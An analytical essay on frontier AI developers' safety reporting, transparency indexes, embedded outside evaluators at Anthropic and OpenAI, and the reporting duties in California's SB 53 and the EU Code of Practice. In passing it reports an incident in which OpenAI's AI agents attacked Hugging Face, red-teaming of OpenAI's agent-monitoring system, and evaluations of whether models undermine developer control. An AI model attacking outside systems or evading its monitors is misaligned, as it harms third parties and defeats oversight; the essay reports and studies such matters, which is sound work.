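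Meta has since moved on to its Muse models, and its report on the first of them, Muse Spark, is reportedly about 160 pages long. If that figure is right, no other developer's documentation grew as much in so short a time. The Future of Life Institute raised Meta's overall grade from D to D+ in its Summer 2026 index and moved it from sixth place to fourth, praising the detail in Meta's new safety framework about how it identifies risks. The index covers evidence only through June 3, so the grade can't reflect Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October. Meta's reporting was very thin in 2025 and grew in 2026, but one long report isn't enough to show a lasting change.

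### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

The three Chinese developers in the institute's 2026 index, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, had little safety reporting to cut. In July 2025, the institute found nothing on safety tests in DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1. The report on Z.ai's GLM-4 had one page of safety results and nothing on dangerous capabilities. A year later, the institute gave all three developers an F for risk assessment, but it found Z.ai more transparent than the other two, and Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

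None of them had published a full safety framework. This probably explains much of what they left unreported, because a company with no capability thresholds does not have to justify a judgment about whether its model has crossed one. The French developer Mistral also had no framework and came last of the nine companies, so the pattern is not specific to Chinese companies. The reporting of all four has always been thin.

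### What the two indexes measure

Only some of the Future of Life Institute's grades are useful as an independent check on this record. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Going by their names, two of the areas should measure reporting.

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | C+ |
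| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- | D |
| Alibaba | F | D | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D |

The institute reported that OpenAI now leads on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade, so the lead must be small. The grade also measures how well a company tests, using six indicators that include uplift trials, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. A company could test very well and publish little, although the panel would have trouble discovering this because it relies mostly on public documents.

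The information sharing indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), how it engages with proposed laws, whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. None of these indicators shows whether a card had fewer test results than the previous one.

The index's overall grades can move in the opposite direction from the level of detail in a developer's cards. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while publishing more about its models than it had for Grok 3. The index also covers current harms, where xAI got an F, so the fall isn't evidence that its cards became thinner. Google DeepMind's overall grade stayed at C while its reporting became thinner, and the index stopped collecting evidence before that reporting improved in August.

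Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs a broader index of transparency in general. It includes subjects such as training data and computing power, which are of little use in judging whether a model could help make a weapon. Stanford CRFM (2025) assessed one leading model or model family from each of 13 companies. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The Stanford team had to prepare the reports for the other six, which included Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

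Meta submitted a report and Anthropic did not, although Anthropic had published by far the longest card of that generation and Meta had published only one page on frontier risks. The openness that Stanford measures is evidently different from detail about dangerous capabilities. Both indexes are useful for comparing companies at one point in time, but determining whether a company has started to disclose less requires comparing its own documents side by side.

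### Speed, small updates and cost

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that pressure to be first was lowering safety standards across the industry. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that if companies couldn't keep even their own voluntary promises, they were releasing models too quickly.

A fast release schedule explains late cards well, but thin ones less well. By their own accounts, Google and xAI both had test results before they had a document to put them in. Google's list has 16 Gemini cards dated between February and early November 2026, or roughly one every two and a half weeks, and nobody could expect a 90-page report with each. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within two months of each other and published a substantial assessment of both. A fast schedule makes a company choose what to write up, but it doesn't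 explain leaving the cyber scores of its most advanced model out of a table that already has a row for them.

A small update is a better reason for thinner reporting, and three of Google's four shortest entries are for cheaper Flash models. That reason weakens as the update gets larger. Bankston warned in April 2025 that a model fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original, so the original's results may not carry over.

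A company can also make a model more capable without retraining it. Shortly before Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google released a major upgrade to Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computing power on each question. Google published no safety results at the time. According to Mowshowitz, Google's position was that its framework did not require them, but that the company had done extra testing and would share it soon. The results appeared in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

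Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong problem. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could already get more out of an existing model than Deep Think offered, so developers should test each model at high spending from the start. In his view, if a company had already tested its model with $1,000 of computing per question, a new mode that spent $100 would need no new assessment.

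Mowshowitz replied that Google should report a test in either case. If outsiders could already match Deep Think, Google should have tested the original model that way, and if they couldn't, the upgrade needed its own tests. He also pointed out that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully is part of the difficulty, and that Google had removed that difficulty for everyone, including attackers.

Google DeepMind eventually reported that Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary model on cyber tasks after accounting for the cost of computing, and no better even at high spending. The delay probably did no harm, but the company had to run the tests to know that, and outsiders had to wait for it to report the results.

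Cost is a poor explanation for the thinner reporting on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had already paid for the full evaluation. It is a reasonable explanation when a company skips an expensive test, such as an uplift trial, and says so. Shah would answer that preparing results for publication is also expensive. That may be true of a new test whose method is still changing, but Google had published scores for both sets of cyber challenges three months earlier.

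Companies may also have learned that a short card attracts less criticism. Nathan Calvin, who asked publicly where the Deep Think card was, worried about "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that disclose nothing avoid it. Readers found dozens of faults in Anthropic's longest cards because the cards gave them so much to check, whereas Grok 3 drew only the complaint that it had no card.

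In 2026, however, Google and Meta both published much longer reports than they had a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies, including these two and xAI, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. These deadlines may have prompted the longer reports, although more capable models would also have given Google and Meta more to explain.

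## Whether auditors and regulators can stand in for published detail

Developers have started letting independent testers examine unpublished material, and in Europe they send some of it to a regulator. Shah's hope that auditors could do most of the checking is most plausible when a score alone leaves out a lot. For example, an auditor could read the transcripts of the 13 simulated cyberattacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete and see how far the model got in each one and whether the grading was right. An auditor can also find out about tests that the company ran but never mentioned.

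When a company shows evidence to an auditor but doesn't publish it, everyone else sees only the auditor's verdict. How much they can rely on that verdict depends on what the auditor saw, who could edit the report, and whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient with the company.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff "employee-like access", which it presented as a way to be publicly accountable for decisions that depend on information it can't publish. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal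 AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

These terms are new. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start.

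METR used its deeper access to study how much faster Anthropic's AI research had become. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, headcount and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models.

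The work turned up a difference that no reader of the public documents could have found. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", its warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

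Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, which a careful reader would most want to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

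This is good evidence that an insider can judge a claim better than a reader can. It also supports publication, because the public benefited only when METR could describe what it had found.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

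A trusted summary is nearly as good as the evidence when the evidence clearly points one way. Here, METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its estimate of the speed-up was very uncertain. METR published its analysis of benchmark scores, so readers can examine that part of the reasoning. The analysis gives a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 for models from all developers. Readers can't tell whether the redacted material would have moved them towards the lower or the higher figure.

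### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that the company would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes what each will do.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
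|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a study of OpenAI's monitoring may follow |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
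| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

All four study how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. None is assigned to check biology or hacking scores, so for now the program can't replace the detail missing from those parts of a card. METR's work at Anthropic covered automated research but not weapons. SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models, but Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

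However, the assessors will see things that a card rarely covers. Testers have usually examined a model shortly before release. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's AI agents attacked a site where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that pre-release tests could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

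That makes one restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* especially serious. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including its raw written reasoning, but can publish results only about released models. If the internal model turns out to be the worrying one, the public won't learn this from Transluce, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will, because it gets the complete report.

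OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo to redact non-public information. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavorable, though the redactions can cover the evidence behind it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

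Critics mostly objected to the limits on assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

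Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. Readers will then be able to judge the program by OpenAI's refusals as well as by the findings, but they can't do so yet because Transluce's six weeks begin in December and Apollo's four months run into 2027.

Earlier work suggests that useful findings can survive company review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

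### What reports leave out about the testers

Two auditors could publish the same sentence of approval even if one catches far more errors than the other. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 safety verdicts are wrong. A demanding auditor objects to 70% of the wrong verdicts and, by mistake, to 5% of the right ones. That auditor endorses 30 wrong verdicts and 855 right ones, so an endorsed verdict has about a 3% chance of being wrong. If a friendly auditor objects to only 10% of the wrong verdicts and none of the right ones, that chance is about 9%, compared with 10% without an auditor.

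To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know who the testers were, what they could see and what they stood to gain. Older reports rarely included this. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 evaluation reports they studied described the testers' expertise, but only three described their background. Going by their table of scores, 13 reports disclosed nothing about the testers' access and resources, and 17 disclosed nothing about how they were chosen or paid.

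Outside testers were no better than developers at disclosing selection and payment. The sample includes seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and all seven scored zero on this. The testers have improved a good deal since the sample ended in February 2025. METR now opens its reviews by explaining its access and what the company could redact, and Transluce published its terms before starting work.

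Auditors can have conflicts of interest besides payment. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thought Goodfire's part of the program looked like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it shouldn't be counted as an independent audit.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union both require reporting on dangerous capabilities, but most of the detail goes to different readers in each. California's SB 53 applies its fuller duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

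| | California's SB 53 | The EU's Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | In effect since January 1, 2026 | The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 |
| For the public | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
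| For officials | Summaries of risk assessments about the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | The full framework and a full report on each covered model |
| What the public version can omit | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

The Californian law sets a low minimum. A developer has to publish a summary of its results, but the law doesn't specify that the summary must include the number of questions, the human baseline or the margin of error. The summary can go in a system card, and the law encourages, but doesn't require, anything more. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro card came out less than two months after the law took effect and left out the cyber scores, which nothing in the law's list clearly requires.

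SB 53 is stricter about timing, requiring a developer to publish its report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break the law. A company that redacts anything must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Officials in Europe get much more. Under the Code, a developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and include random samples of questions and responses from the relevant tests. Reed and colleagues found no concrete statement of such conditions, and no sample question, in the 2025 reports. A developer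 may now have to give the regulator both, but can leave them out of its public card.

Outsiders can't tell how much detail the Code has moved into confidential reports, because they would need to compare the confidential and published versions. The Code might also lead companies to publish more, since a company that has written a long report for the AI Office can publish an edited copy with little extra work. Google DeepMind's report of more than 90 pages on Gemini 4 came out two months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and its title, *Safety & Security Report*, closely follows the Code's name for the document that goes to the regulator. The timing is consistent with the Code having encouraged publication, but Anthropic's cards had passed a hundred pages before either set of duties applied.

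### Consent, staff and shared knowledge

Most auditors have access to these companies because the companies grant it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

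METR's record is some evidence that it is independent of Anthropic. Donors fund it, and METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. It has also disagreed with the company in public, over the evidence in the February Risk Report and again over the August threshold, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do.

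But METR needs Anthropic's permission. Throwing the evaluators out would embarrass Anthropic, which gives them some protection. That protection is much weaker if a company narrows the scope a little each year or picks a friendlier auditor next time. SB 53 doesn't solve the problem, because it only requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and they can lawfully use none. The EU Code goes further. Under it, developers are generally expected to have independent outside testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

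METR's study at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time to answer one question about one company. At that rate, studying three kinds of dangerous capability at five companies twice a year would take about 16 people working full-time. Governments could easily afford to pay them, but few people have the skills, and the companies want to hire them too. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so the office already relies on some of the same experts who assess the companies it regulates.

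A regulator also has powers that METR lacks. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that refuses, and a company can't end the relationship while it sells its model in Europe. Even a small staff could use these powers effectively by examining a few reports closely, since a company wouldn't know in advance which ones. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials can enforce the ban only if they can find out what the company knew. METR could find this out at Anthropic because it had both versions of the report.

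More staff would not help the researchers who never see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, Cotra writes, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Publication also gives access to scientists who would be harmed by a catastrophe but don't profit from faster progress. And it lets outsiders check the evaluators' work, because they can't tell a thorough investigation from a lazy one if an evaluator publishes only an overall judgment.

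She also doubts that there is much for an auditor to verify yet. A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed rules, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has agreed on how to check them. Her argument about loss of control applies less to biology tests, which have scores and human baselines, although nobody has settled what score would be dangerous.

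The usual reply is that publishing some evidence would do harm. Anthropic redacted METR's findings because competitors could have used them, while Cotra wants competitors to learn from each other. Both can be right because they have different information in mind. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a rival build dangerous models sooner, but details of how it monitors its AI agents would mostly help a rival monitor its own. Organizations that hold confidential information also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

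The evaluators mostly don't ask for their assessments to replace publication. Transluce writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that check a developer's specific claims and report the results publicly. If companies themselves published the basic facts about each test, auditors could focus on what can't be published, such as the full transcripts of weapons tests.
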